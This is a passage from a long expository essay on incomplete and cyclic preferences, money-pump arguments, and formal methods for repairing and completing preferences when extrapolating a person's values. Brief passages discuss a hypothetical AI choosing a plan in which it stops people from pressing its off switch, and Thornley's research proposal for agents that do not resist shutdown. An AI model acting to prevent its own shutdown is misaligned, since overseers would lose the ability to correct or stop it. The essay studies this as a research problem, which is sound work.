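Someone who gives up T+ for R and then refuses T may seem to prefer R to T. If every choice restricts later ones in this way, their preferences may gradually become complete in practice. In the comments on Petersen's article, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that the rule only moves this process to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that the agent then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

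Petersen replies that what matters is which plans the agent could have chosen. Suppose the agent may choose either R or T+ and picks R. If it faces the same choice again, it may pick T+, so its first choice did not reveal a strict preference. It is not indifferent between R and T+ either, because it also does not rank R against T, even though it prefers T+ to T.

Surprise offers are harder for this reply to handle, because an agent can't plan for an option it doesn't know exists. A job-seeker who swapped T+ for R and then receives an unexpected offer of T must keep R, although they never ranked R above T. Petersen accepts that in practice the agent then acts as if it had some of the missing rankings, but proves that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups such that the agent ranks every pair within a group and no pair across groups. If its preferences are transitive and no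 chance events intervene, at least one option from each group will always remain open. For the job-seeker, these are the best teaching post and the best research post. The policy can exclude inferior versions of each, but it never has to rule out either career.

Wentworth's objection still matters if the AI is meant to remain neutral in its actions. An AI might start with no preference about whether someone presses its off switch, then pick a plan in which nobody presses it and prevent people from doing so. The fact that it could have picked another plan would not be very reassuring. Petersen answers that Thornley's full proposal includes further conditions to rule this out.

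### Gains from committing in advance

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them, even if nobody can force the agents into a loss. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and change its topping only if both agree.

| Topping | Value to Wentworth | Value to Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 2 | 1 |
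| pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two toppings. So as a pair, they have the same pattern of preferences as the job-seeker, with mushroom as T, pepperoni as T+ and anchovy as R. Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

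Suppose that over 90 evenings Lorell and Wentworth receive mushroom 60 times, with an offer to swap it for anchovy, and anchovy 30 times, with an offer to swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they eat 60 mushroom and 30 anchovy pizzas, for a total value of 150 for each person. If they instead sign a contract beforehand, Lorell gives up the veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni, and a coin toss at the signing decides whether Wentworth gives up the veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. On average they then eat 30 pizzas of each kind, for a total value of 180 for each person. Compared with keeping both vetoes, they expect 30 fewer mushroom pizzas, 30 more pepperoni and the same number of anchovy.

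Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with the job-seeker's pattern of gaps can always find a suitable mixture of commitments, and that it will keep making such commitments until a utility function can represent its preferences. Their argument uses a stricter standard than Gustafsson's, which rules out paying for what one could have kept but allows missing a gain.

Thornley replies in a comment that the gain comes from abandoning a short-sighted veto, which agents can do without completing their preferences. Thornley's *Caprice Rule* treats an agent with gaps as having several utility functions. The agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one, and it may choose freely among the rest. Suppose the job-seeker has T and knows that accepting R will let them swap R for T+. Keeping T is then worse than making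 both swaps, so they will accept R.

Wentworth objects that agents often don't know what offers are coming. Thornley answers with a case in which the job-seeker, if they take R, has a 50% chance of later being offered T+. If they would accept that offer with probability p, taking R gives them T+ with probability 0.5p and R otherwise. They can compare this gamble with T, and if they have no ranking of the two, neither choice is a sure loss. Agents who don't foresee the later offer may miss T+, but they won't know what they missed, so they will have no incentive to change their preferences.

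A far-sighted designer could still commit a short-sighted agent in advance. But Thornley points out that this helps only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose taking R would lead to T+ half the time, and taking T would lead to R+, a better research post, the other half. An agent that chooses T with probability p misses the better post with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

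Committing the agent to either post in advance changes p but not the result.

The contract also works best when trades are frequent and reversible. One reader gives the example of two people who would never trade their own life for the other's. They can't compensate each other over many rounds, because the first trade would kill one of them. Many choices that matter to extrapolation, including choosing a career, are closer to this than to ordering pizza. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the contract may fail if the parties expect different offers.

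These replies show that agents don't need to complete their preferences to get the gains, but they don't show that agents would resist completing them. Wentworth points out that in Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its preferences as they are and completing them. Thornley agrees that this remains a problem. A designer who wants an AI to keep a gap in its preferences may need more than a lack of pressure to close it.

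### Why the argument for transitivity needs completeness

In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the usual money-pump argument for transitivity fails if people can rationally have no ranking of two options. The paper's example is a career as a clarinettist and one in law.

Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has no ranking of X and Z. They hold X, and the trader offers to swap it for X minus a fee, then for Y, then for Z, as in the Upfront pump. At the last offer they might keep X, since nothing requires them to take Z. Refusing the second offer might therefore leave them with X, which they prefer to Y, so they need not accept Y. Then they have no reason to pay the fee at the first offer. If their preferences were complete but not transitive, they would either prefer Z to X or rank the two level. The pump works if they prefer Z to X.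 If they rank the two level, making X slightly worse creates a cycle of strict preferences, and the pump works on that too.

Gustafsson adds that the argument does work if preferences may be indeterminate but must be complete. It may then be unsettled which career a person prefers, but they rank the two on every way of settling it. Any way of settling it that violates transitivity therefore contains a cycle. So the pump's success depends on whether people like the job-seeker have no ranking or a vague one, and we may not be able to distinguish these with the small-improvement test.

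*Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the problem by first defending completeness, then relying on it to argue for the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, including those that govern gambles. Its argument against contradictory preferences doesn't rely on completeness, so we can accept missing rankings and still hold that every cycle with a strict preference is irrational. Without completeness, however, these arguments no longer show that a rational person must maximise expected utility.

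Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that if people should never disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative, any plausible decision theory for people with gaps in their preferences will violate transitivity. Thornley's proof assumes transitive strict preferences, so it may not extend to all choices under uncertainty. Petersen's theorems could still apply if the violation takes the form of a gap, but not if it creates a cycle.

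### The two cases compared

| | Contradictory preferences | Preferences with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Example | the house-hunter | the job-seeker |
| Simplest pump | the Upfront pump, which is forcing | the Single-Souring pump, which is non-forcing |
| Shared assumptions | foresight; paying for what one could keep is irrational; past options don't bear on present choice; rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation | the same |
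| Additional assumptions | every strict preference is worth some payment | gaps survive small worsenings on both sides; rational decomposition; future-choice independence |
| Effect of keeping to a plan that avoids the loss | the person acts against a strict preference | the person never acts against a strict preference |
| Conclusion if the argument succeeds | at least one preference in the cycle must change | every gap must close |

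The argument against contradictory preferences is stronger than the one against missing rankings because it needs fewer controversial assumptions and because the house-hunter is harder to defend. A critic of either argument can deny that only present options matter. But to defend the house-hunter this way, the critic must claim that people should sometimes choose against their preferences. Defending the job-seeker only requires claiming that people may consider past options when they have no preference.

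Neither argument shows which new ranking the person should adopt. The job-seeker could put R above T+, between T+ and T, or below T. All three rankings prevent the loss, but they don't all lead to the same career. In the Single-Souring pump, the job-seeker would end up with R on the first ranking and T+ on the other two.

### Does the argument apply to the person or to the AI?

Gustafsson's argument is about the person, but it does not require people to have compared every possible pair of options. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can work out sums it does not store. On this view, a pair of posts that the job-seeker has never considered is not yet a gap in their preferences. The argument applies only if they would still have no ranking after comparing the two.

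If extrapolation still leaves some options unranked, someone who accepts all of Gustafsson's assumptions must conclude that the person's preferences are still irrational. Anyone who rejects rational decomposition, future-choice independence or the claim that past options never matter can leave those options unranked. All three assumptions are open to serious doubt, so the money pump alone is a weak reason to give the job-seeker a ranking they don't have.

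The AI may make these trades on the job-seeker's behalf. If it trades T+ for R and then R for T, the job-seeker loses the raise. Its designer can prevent this by having it follow Thornley's policy, without deciding whether teaching or research is better for the person. This would not work for a target with a cycle, because the AI would have to override one of the person's preferences, and the designer would need some basis for choosing which one.

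*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful without resisting shutdown. This proposal would be in doubt if money pumps showed that capable agents must have complete preferences, but Thornley's policy and Petersen's theorems suggest that money pumps don't show this, at least for agents that remember what they have turned down.

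If more than one system acts for the person, they must share that memory. If one AI swaps T+ for R and another takes over without a record of the trade, the second may swap R for T. The job-seeker's preferences permit both swaps, but the job-seeker would end up without the raise.

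## How can contradictions be repaired, and what does each repair give up?

The house-hunter prefers the flat (F) to the house (H) by 3 units of strength, the house to the cottage (C) by 2, and the cottage to the flat by 1. If the argument against cycles succeeds, at least one of these preferences has to change, but the money pump can't show which. Researchers have designed several general rules for choosing, and they give different results even on this small example. Changing the preferences as little as possible gives an order, fitting a score to each home gives a tie, and keeping only the preferences that nothing contradicts leaves all three homes unranked.

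### Changing as little as possible

Giving up any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle, and each choice puts a different home first, as we saw with the Upfront pump. If we judge repairs by the number of preferences dropped, all three are therefore equally good. If we judge them by the total strength of the preferences dropped, the best repair is to drop "cottage over flat", which has a strength of only 1 unit. The order becomes flat, house, cottage. By transitivity, the house-hunter must then prefer the flat to the cottage, which is the reverse of the preference they gave up.

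*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (niplav, 2024), an essay by a pseudonymous researcher, studies the counting version in detail. It draws a person's preferences as a diagram, with an arrow from each option to every option they like less. Each edit adds or removes one arrow. *Minimal editing* looks for the complete orders without ties that take the fewest edits to reach. The house-hunter's preferences need at least two edits, one to remove an arrow and one to add its reverse.

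The essay's main theorem is that minimal editing always gives the same results as a procedure with two stages. The first stage removes the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle, and the second fills the gaps in every way that fits the remaining arrows. A short calculation shows why. A complete order of n options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows. If someone starts with m arrows and we remove r of them, we have to add n(n − 1)/2 − (m − r), so the total number of edits is

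r + n(n − 1)/2 − (m − r) = 2r + n(n − 1)/2 − m.

Only r depends on our choices, so making the fewest removals always gives the fewest edits. Every way of filling the gaps takes the same number of edits, so minimal editing gives no basis for choosing among them. For the job-seeker, who has one ranking and two gaps, it returns all three possible places for the research post. It also has to break every tie, because a tie counts as a pair of arrows in opposite directions.

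The essay proves that finding the smallest set of preferences to remove is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of options. Trying every possible order would mean checking about 2.4 quintillion of them for just twenty options. Programmers can use approximations, but these may remove more preferences than necessary.

### When new knowledge causes the contradiction

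Learning something can also make a person's preferences contradictory, and extrapolation is meant to have people learn more. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan describe Alice, who prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas. She then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples, and now prefers bananas to apples. To keep her preferences consistent, she must give up her old preference for apples over bananas, along with enough of her other preferences that it no longer follows by transitivity.

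Giving up two more preferences is enough, and Alechina and colleagues show two ways to do it. If Alice drops her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, bananas rise from last place to first. If she drops her preferences for apples over pears and oranges, apples fall from first place to last. A third way is to drop her preferences for oranges over bananas and for apples over pears, which gives the order pears, bananas, apples, oranges.

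Alice has learned something good about bananas and nothing bad about apples, so the first repair seems the most sensible. Counting can't identify that repair because the diagram doesn't show the reason for the change. A designer who extrapolates someone's values by adding facts would therefore need to record which options each fact is about.

Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that removes a single preference in time proportional to the number of options, but they prove that removing a set of preferences with the fewest losses is again NP-hard. They also distinguish between judging two options incomparable and having no opinion about them. A judgement of incomparability conflicts with any later ranking of the pair, so a repair may have to give up that judgement.

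### Why counting and weighing can disagree

Suppose the house-hunter also considers a converted barn. As with the cottage, they prefer the house to the barn by 2 and the barn to the flat by 1. They don't rank the barn against the cottage. There are now two cycles, and both include the preference for the flat over the house.

The counting rule drops that one preference, even though it is the house-hunter's strongest, which puts the house first and the flat last. The rule that adds up strengths keeps it, because dropping it would lose 3, while dropping the preferences for the cottage and the barn over the flat loses only 1 + 1. The flat therefore stays in first place.

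How someone draws up the list of options can change the ranking under either rule. If the trader's brochure contained four nearly identical cottages, the penalty for keeping "flat over house" would be 4 units and the penalty for dropping it would still be 3, so both rules would now put the flat last, even though the house-hunter has learned nothing about the flat or the house.

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has proposed dropping the preference that is least integrated with the person's others. If integration means support from other preferences, "flat over house" would probably be dropped again, and the extra cottages cause the same problem. The proposal might work better if integration depended on reasons. A preference for the flat that rests on the house-hunter's job, friends and dislike of driving is well integrated however many cottages are for sale. *Preference revision and Bayesian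 updating* develops a related theory of minimal change, which holds a person's more trusted preferences fixed while revising the rest, but using it still requires finding out which preferences the person trusts.

### Fitting a score to every option

Another approach keeps no preference exactly, but gives each option a score and makes the differences between scores match the strengths as closely as possible. The best-known method of this kind is *HodgeRank*, which Jiang and colleagues developed for combining the ratings of many voters and which niplav applies to one person's preferences. For the three homes, we look for scores f, h and c that minimise

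(f − h − 3)² + (h − c − 2)² + (c − f − 1)².

Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so we can require the scores to sum to zero. When the person has compared every pair, each score is then the total by which an option wins, minus the total by which it loses, divided by the number of options:

- flat: (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- house: (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3
- cottage: (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

The flat comes first, and the house and the cottage tie. The next table compares the scores with the original preferences.

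| Preference | Original strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat over house | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| house over cottage | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| cottage over flat | 1 | −1 | 2 |

HodgeRank splits the preferences into a part that scores can represent and a circular part with a strength of 2, which is the average of the three strengths. The house and the cottage tie only because the preference between them has exactly this average strength. If that preference had a strength of 2.1, the house would come out slightly ahead.

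The squared strengths sum to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the circular part accounts for 12 of that. By this measure, the scores capture only a seventh of what the house-hunter reported. An AI that received only the scores could not tell that anything was missing, but a designer could easily pass on the circular part as a warning.

Unlike a gap, the tie also implies that one new coat of paint on the cottage should make the house-hunter prefer it to the house. That is a strong claim about someone who said they prefer the house by 2 units.

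HodgeRank has practical advantages over minimal editing. It always gives exactly one set of scores once the constant is fixed, it runs in polynomial time, and it accepts missing comparisons. But its answer depends on the size of the reported strengths, not just their order. If the house-hunter exaggerated their preference for the house over the cottage, giving it a strength of 6, the house would overtake the flat as well, although they said nothing new about the flat. In the voting version, niplav shows that a voter can gain by misreporting strengths this way.

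The algorithm can also give some comparisons more weight than others. In the voting version, each comparison is weighted by the number of voters who made it. For one person, the weight could reflect how carefully they considered the pair. Suppose the house-hunter had thought twice as hard about the flat and the house. Doubling the weight of that comparison puts the cottage 0.4 above the house, which contradicts the house-hunter's only direct comparison of those two homes.

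When the person has compared every pair and all comparisons count equally, HodgeRank gives the same order as the Borda count, the points system in which a better hotel in New York changed the order of two other cities. HodgeRank's order of two options can therefore also depend on a third. If the house-hunter also considers a houseboat, which they like 1 unit less than the flat or the house and 2 units less than the cottage, the scores become 3/4 for the flat, 1/4 for the cottage, 0 for the house and −1 for the houseboat. Adding the houseboat breaks the tie between the cottage and the house in the cottage's favour, even though the houseboat ranks last.

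Two earlier proposals are similar. In 2020 Aird, working with Justin Shovelain, represented preferences as a field of arrows. Each point is a situation, such as a combination of wealth and security, and the arrow there shows which way the person would like to move and how much. Contradictory preferences appear as *curl*, a tendency of the arrows to swirl. The Helmholtz decomposition splits such a field into a part without curl and a part that only swirls, and Aird suggested keeping the first as a consistent version of the person's values. Aird and Shovelain had not yet tried this method and were unsure whether it would work with more than three dimensions. The other proposal, HodgeRank, does much the same for a finite list of options.

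In 2022 Jan Kirchner trained a neural network to assign scores from pairwise comparisons, and niplav reports that it recovered the correct order even when 10% of the comparisons were noise. This is encouraging for cycles caused by slips of attention. However, a correct order existed in that case, and it is not clear that the house-hunter has one.

### Keeping only what nothing contradicts

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, also assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking underneath, which mistakes have distorted. When the choices are too conflicted to recover it, though, Nishimura's method leaves gaps. The *transitive core* ranks X at least as high as Y only if two conditions hold for every option Z:

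- if the person ranks Z at least as high as X, they also rank Z at least as high as Y;
- if they rank Y at least as high as Z, they also rank X at least as high as Z.

To test "flat over house", let Z be the cottage. The house-hunter ranks the cottage above the flat, so the first condition requires them to rank it at least as high as the house. But they rank the house above the cottage, so the core drops "flat over house". It drops "cottage over flat" in the same way when Z is the house, and "house over cottage" when Z is the flat. This leaves all three homes unranked, however strong each preference is.

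Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only rule that satisfies six axioms:

1. *Prudence.* The rule never ranks X at least as high as Y unless the person's choices do.
2. *Principle of revealed preferences.* It keeps every ranking that belongs to no cycle.
3. *Neutrality.* The names of the options make no difference.
4. *Inverse.* Turning all the preferences upside down turns the result upside down.
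5. *Downward consistency.* A ranking that survives on a long list of options survives on any shorter list that contains both.
6. *Upward consistency.* A ranking that survives next to each third option separately survives next to all of them together.

Neutrality forces the three gaps. If we rename the flat "house", the house "cottage" and the cottage "flat", the cycle is unchanged, so a neutral rule that keeps one of the preferences must keep all three. Transitivity would then require it to rank the house at least as high as the flat, which would violate prudence. This argument works only if the three preferences are interchangeable. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 they are not, so anyone who trusts the strengths has good reason to want a different rule.

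In longer cycles, the core can distinguish between preferences even without strengths. Suppose someone prefers the lower-numbered home in every pair of six homes, except that they prefer home 6 to home 1. Each of the 15 preferences belongs to some cycle, so a rule that deleted every preference in a cycle would leave none.

| Method, without strengths | Result, best first |
|---|---|
| Minimal editing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
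| HodgeRank | 1 and 2 tied, then 3, then 4, then 5 and 6 tied |
| Transitive core | 2, 3, 4, 5, with homes 1 and 6 unranked against everything |

All three methods agree about homes 2 to 5, but they differ in how much weight they give the judgements about the other two. Minimal editing treats the single odd preference as the mistake, which seems the best guess here. The core avoids that guess but gives up nine of the 15 rankings.

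The core does better with the coffee drinker, who can't taste a single grain of sugar. Suppose the drinker prefers less sugar but notices a difference only when it exceeds 50 grains. They rank a 100-grain cup level with a 101-grain cup. They also rank the 101-grain cup level with a 151-grain cup, but they prefer the 100-grain cup to the 151-grain one. Because the first two cups compare differently with the third, the core ranks the 100-grain cup strictly above the 101-grain cup. The same reasoning works for every pair of neighbours, which gives a complete ranking from least sugar to most. This is a systematic version of Gustafsson's point about lumps of sugar. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the underlying order in a broad class of such cases, as long as the options differ by enough.

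But the core needs complete preferences to start with. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and has no ranking of X and Z. These preferences don't contradict each other, but the core deletes both. "X over Y" fails the second condition because Y ranks at least as high as Z and X does not. "Y over Z" fails the first condition because X ranks at least as high as Y but not at least as high as Z. According to Nishimura, no rule satisfies all six axioms once the input may contain gaps, and finding a reliable rule for that case is an open question. This is a serious limitation for extrapolation, since an ordinary person's preferences are likely to have both gaps and contradictions.

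### Asking for a choice among all three

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base their standard of welfare directly on choices, without assuming that a true ranking lies behind them. They rank X above Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available. Unlike the other methods, theirs uses choices from larger sets as well as pairs.

One of their examples has the same structure as the house-hunter's cycle. Suppose the house-hunter takes the flat when offered all three homes. The flat ranks above the house because they never take the house when the flat is available. The house ranks above the cottage because they never take the cottage when the house is available. But the flat and the cottage remain unranked, because they take the cottage when only those two are available and the flat when the house is available too. If they had taken the house from all three, the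 flat and the house would be unranked instead, and if they had taken the cottage, the house and the cottage would be.

The answer to one extra question therefore determines which preference to drop, and that preference is dropped, not reversed. The table shows the results for all the methods covered so far.

| Method | Flat and house | House and cottage | Cottage and flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | F ≻ H | H ≻ C | C ≻ F |
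| Drop the weakest | F ≻ H | H ≻ C | F ≻ C |
| HodgeRank | F ≻ H | H ~ C | F ≻ C |
| Transitive core | F ∥ H | H ∥ C | C ∥ F |
| Bernheim and Rangel, if the house-hunter takes the flat from all three | F ≻ H | H ≻ C | C ∥ F |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation never contains a cycle of strict rankings if we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. If we knew only the choices from the three pairs, the relation would reproduce the original cycle. The relation isn't always transitive, and it isn't in this example, but the person can still add "flat over cottage" later without contradicting anything.

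They also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling a choice. A criterion overrules a choice when it ranks what the person chose below another option they had at the time. Dropping the weakest preference does this, because it ranks the flat above the cottage even though the house-hunter takes the cottage when offered just those two. That ranking may be right, but it needs a justification from outside the choices.

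This restraint leaves more pairs of options unranked as choices become less stable. If the house-hunter is offered all three homes each day and picks the flat on Monday, the house on Tuesday and the cottage on Wednesday, every pair becomes unranked. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who picks one option when the moment comes but would have picked the other a day earlier. Some people will trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, and others the later one because it was closer to the experience. We can't tell from the choices alone which to trust, so the two options stay unranked unless an analyst excludes one of the choices as a poor guide. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions, for instance when the person was confused or manipulated, but want analysts to state and defend them.

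### How much of the original survives?

A repair can damage parts of a person's preferences that were already consistent. Someone might have consistent preferences about fruit and about dairy products, but contradictory ones about food in general. We would hope that a repair leaves their ranking of fruit unchanged. niplav tested this by generating every possible diagram of up to five options, and samples of larger ones. For each diagram, niplav found the largest groups of options that the person ranks completely and without contradiction, and checked whether the repair preserved those rankings. The table gives the share of diagrams in which it preserved all of them.

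| Number of options | Minimal editing | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 69.3% | 63.9% |
| 10 | not tested | 32.6% |

The figures overstate how well HodgeRank preserves preferences, because the test counts a strict preference as surviving even if it becomes a tie. In a three-option cycle without preference strengths, HodgeRank ties all three options, so every preference counts as surviving. With minimal editing, each preference survives in only two of the three possible repairs.

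Real people's preferences are presumably far more orderly than these diagrams, most of which look like arrows drawn at random, so the percentages reveal little about how often repair would harm anyone. The trend is more informative. As the list of options grows, repair becomes more likely to disturb something that was consistent on its own. This happens in the small barn example, where the house-hunter's preference for the flat over the house is consistent by itself, but every result of minimal editing reverses it.

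The number of equally good answers also grows with the number of options. Minimal editing gives an average of 2.6 answers across all diagrams of three options and 9.4 across all diagrams of five. In the sample with seven options, the average was 36, and fewer than 4% of the diagrams had a single answer. Many of the extra answers come from gaps, which minimal editing fills in every possible way.

niplav proves that any method that protects every consistent group in at least one of its answers must sometimes return a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of options. Suppose a person's preferences form k three-way cycles, stacked so that the person prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. A largest consistent group contains exactly one preference from each cycle, so there are 3ᵏ such groups. Each answer is a single order, which can respect at most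 two of the three preferences in each cycle and so can cover at most 2ᵏ groups. Covering them all therefore takes at least (3/2)ᵏ answers. Thirty options in ten cycles would need at least 58 answers, and sixty options in twenty cycles would need more than 3,300.

If a person prefers everything in one group to everything outside it, minimal editing always keeps that division, however inconsistent the preferences within each group are. The transitive core keeps it too, because no cycle can include options from both groups. niplav conjectures the same for HodgeRank, and found no exception among all diagrams of up to five options or in random samples of diagrams with up to 13. So if the house-hunter prefers any of the three homes to sleeping in a car, none of these methods is likely to rank the car first.

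### Gambles and changing concepts

The methods so far rank outcomes, but an AI usually has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The standard theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, adds two axioms for gambles. Under *continuity*, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Under *independence*, mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

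Many people violate independence in a pattern that Maurice Allais described in 1953. They prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both options include an 89% chance of $1 million in the first choice and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Without these shared chances, the two choices are identical, so independence requires the same answer to both.

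These two preferences contain no cycle, so a method that only looks for cycles would not change them. niplav tried two ways of representing such cases and found neither satisfactory. A diagram with one strength for each pair of outcomes can't record that someone prefers A to B when both are certain but reverses the preference in a gamble. A list of every preference between gambles could record this reversal, but it would be infinitely long, and niplav found no way to repair it, so the problem remains open. Using HodgeRank's scores as utilities to choose between gambles would be legitimate only if the strengths that went into them reflected the person's attitude to risk.

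The result of a repair can also depend on its timing, because people replace the concepts in which they framed their values as they learn more. In niplav's example, someone prefers land animals to flying animals and flying animals to water animals, and then learns to sort the same creatures into mammals, birds, insects and fish. Carrying the old preferences over to the new categories can produce a cycle, since each old category includes animals from several new ones. HodgeRank can remove the cycle, but repairing after every change of concepts may give a different result from repairing once at the end.

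Suppose someone prefers X to M by 1 and M to Y by 1, but has never compared X and Y. If we fit scores with HodgeRank now, X gets 1, M gets 0 and Y gets −1. If the person later discovers that M was a confusion and doesn't exist, X still outranks Y. But if they discover this before we fit the scores, nothing connects X and Y, and HodgeRank ties them. Anyone extrapolating preferences by adding knowledge in stages would therefore have to decide when to make the repair, and no moment is obviously right.

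### Who decides whether a cycle is a fault?

We use each of these methods only after deciding that the cycle needs removing. Armstrong doubts that we can base that decision on consistency. He thinks we call a desire inconsistent only after using a person's meta-preferences to work out which of their desires are real. On this view, the wish to be consistent is one meta-preference among others, and someone may hold it strongly about money but hardly at all about food or companionship.

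Armstrong's example is a person who wants company in some weeks and solitude in others. An extrapolator could treat the variation as an error and keep only one of the wishes. It could accept the variation as a preference for a certain average amount of company. Or it could look for a deeper wish, such as to feel connected, which company usually satisfies. Armstrong thinks each treatment goes wrong if applied everywhere. Correcting every variation would leave a person with hardly any preferences, and accepting every variation would turn each mood into a value. Always looking for deeper wishes might let an AI replace a person's friends with virtual ones, on the grounds that the feeling is the same.

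Some apparent cycles are what a person wants. Armstrong notes that someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose will keep paying to travel in a circle and has no reason to stop. A reader of Aird's essay objects to removing curl for a similar reason. Wanting to move in a circle or a spiral is valid if the arrows show how someone would like the world to change from its present state, but a circular preference among complete histories of the world is inconsistent.

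This suggests that, before repairing anything, an extrapolator could check whether the cycle persists when the person compares whole futures. The house-hunter might be describing which home they would like to move to next. They could then prefer a life spent moving between the flat, the cottage and the house to living in any one of them permanently, and removing the cycle would remove something they value. The interviewer can ask them to compare, for example, ten years in the flat, ten years in the cottage and ten years of moving between homes. A cycle that persists among whole futures is contradictory in the sense used here. As with Maurice and the mountains, the new description has to come from the person, not the extrapolator.

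The gambling addict whom niplav mentions is at the other extreme. Their cyclic preferences lead them to lose money at the casino, although they otherwise care about money. They would judge the cycle bad by their own values, and would probably thank an assistant that helped to remove it. The house-hunter is somewhere in between, because they may want to be consistent and still have no view about which of the three preferences to give up.

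Letting the person repair their preferences one at a time may not work either. In an example from Grace, quoted by niplav, an agent prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is unsure about oranges and pears, and decides to rank them equal. The cycle remains, now with two ties instead of one. The agent would have done better to look at the whole cycle before changing any part of it. An extrapolator could help by showing the person each complete repair, including what it would reverse, and asking which they could accept.

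## Should extrapolation fill in missing rankings?

After a repair removes every cycle, a person's preferences may still have gaps, and a designer who wants a single utility function has to fill them. Mathematicians have proved that this is always possible, but there are usually many ways to do it, so the designer has to choose among them using something other than the person's existing rankings.

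### What can be completed?

A *completion* ranks every pair of options transitively, keeps each of the person's weak preferences, and keeps each strict preference strict. If strict preferences could become ties, we could complete any preferences by declaring every option tied.

Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every transitive strict ranking can be completed, however many gaps it contains. Suzumura proved in 1976 that preferences can be completed if and only if they contain no cycle of weak preferences with at least one strict step. So, as Bossert and Suzumura (2009) point out in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, no weaker condition guarantees a completion.

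We can turn a person's preferences into a full ranking without overruling any of them if they are only incomplete, but not if they are contradictory. This is the sharpest formal difference between the two defects. The coffee drinker, who ranks neighbouring cups as equal but prefers the first to the last, has preferences that can't be completed this way, even though their strict preferences never form a cycle.

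One half of Suzumura's theorem is easy to prove. A transitive ranking that kept every step of the house-hunter's cycle would have to put the flat above itself. For the other half, Lahiri (2002), in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*, gives a construction that works for any finite number of options:

1. Wherever a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, add X ≽ Y. This never turns a strict preference X ≻ Y into a tie, because a tie would need a chain leading back from Y to X, and that chain together with X ≻ Y would be a forbidden cycle.
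2. Collect every option that has nothing strictly above it. There must be at least one. Otherwise we could keep climbing from each option to a better one, and with finitely many options we would eventually come back to one we had passed.
3. Set this top layer aside and repeat step 2 with the remaining options until none are left.
4. Give each option in the last layer 1 point, each option in the layer before it 2 points, and so on.

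If the person ranks X strictly above Y, X leaves before Y and gets more points. If the person ranks X and Y equally, the same options are above both, so they leave together and get the same number of points. The points therefore preserve every ranking the person had.

With infinitely many options, the usual proof that a completion exists relies on the axiom of choice and does not show how to construct one. A complete ranking of infinitely many options may also have no utility function. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, recalls that Gerard Debreu's standard theorem on the existence of utility functions requires the ranking to be continuous as well as complete.

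### How many completions are there?

Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, credit Szpilrajn with a stronger result. If a transitive strict ranking leaves X and Y unranked, it can be completed with X above Y or with Y above X. If we allow ties, X and Y can also be tied. So the job-seeker's other preferences don't determine how to fill in either of the missing rankings, taken one at a time.

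Filling one gap limits how the other can be filled. Research (R) could rank above, level with or below the better-paid teaching post (T+), and the same goes for the original post (T), which makes nine combinations. Only five are consistent with T+ ≻ T: research at the top, level with T+, between the two teaching posts, level with T, or at the bottom. Three of these five completions have no ties.

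The number of completions grows quickly with the number of options. A person who has ranked none of n options has n! completions without ties, which is 6 for three options and 3,628,800 for ten. Someone with many firm preferences can still have a large number of completions. Suppose the job-seeker is considering ten teaching posts and ten research posts, and has ranked the posts within each career but not across careers. The two lists can then be merged in 184,756 ways.

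The number of equally good ways to repair contradictory preferences also grows with the number of options. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports that the average number of equally close repairs rose from 2.6 for three options to 9.4 for five, while the share of preference diagrams with only one closest repair fell from 28% to just under 10%.

Dushnik and Miller also prove that a strict ranking with gaps consists of exactly the comparisons that all its completions share. So if two completions order a pair of options differently, the person has not expressed a preference between those options.

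### Filling gaps by accident

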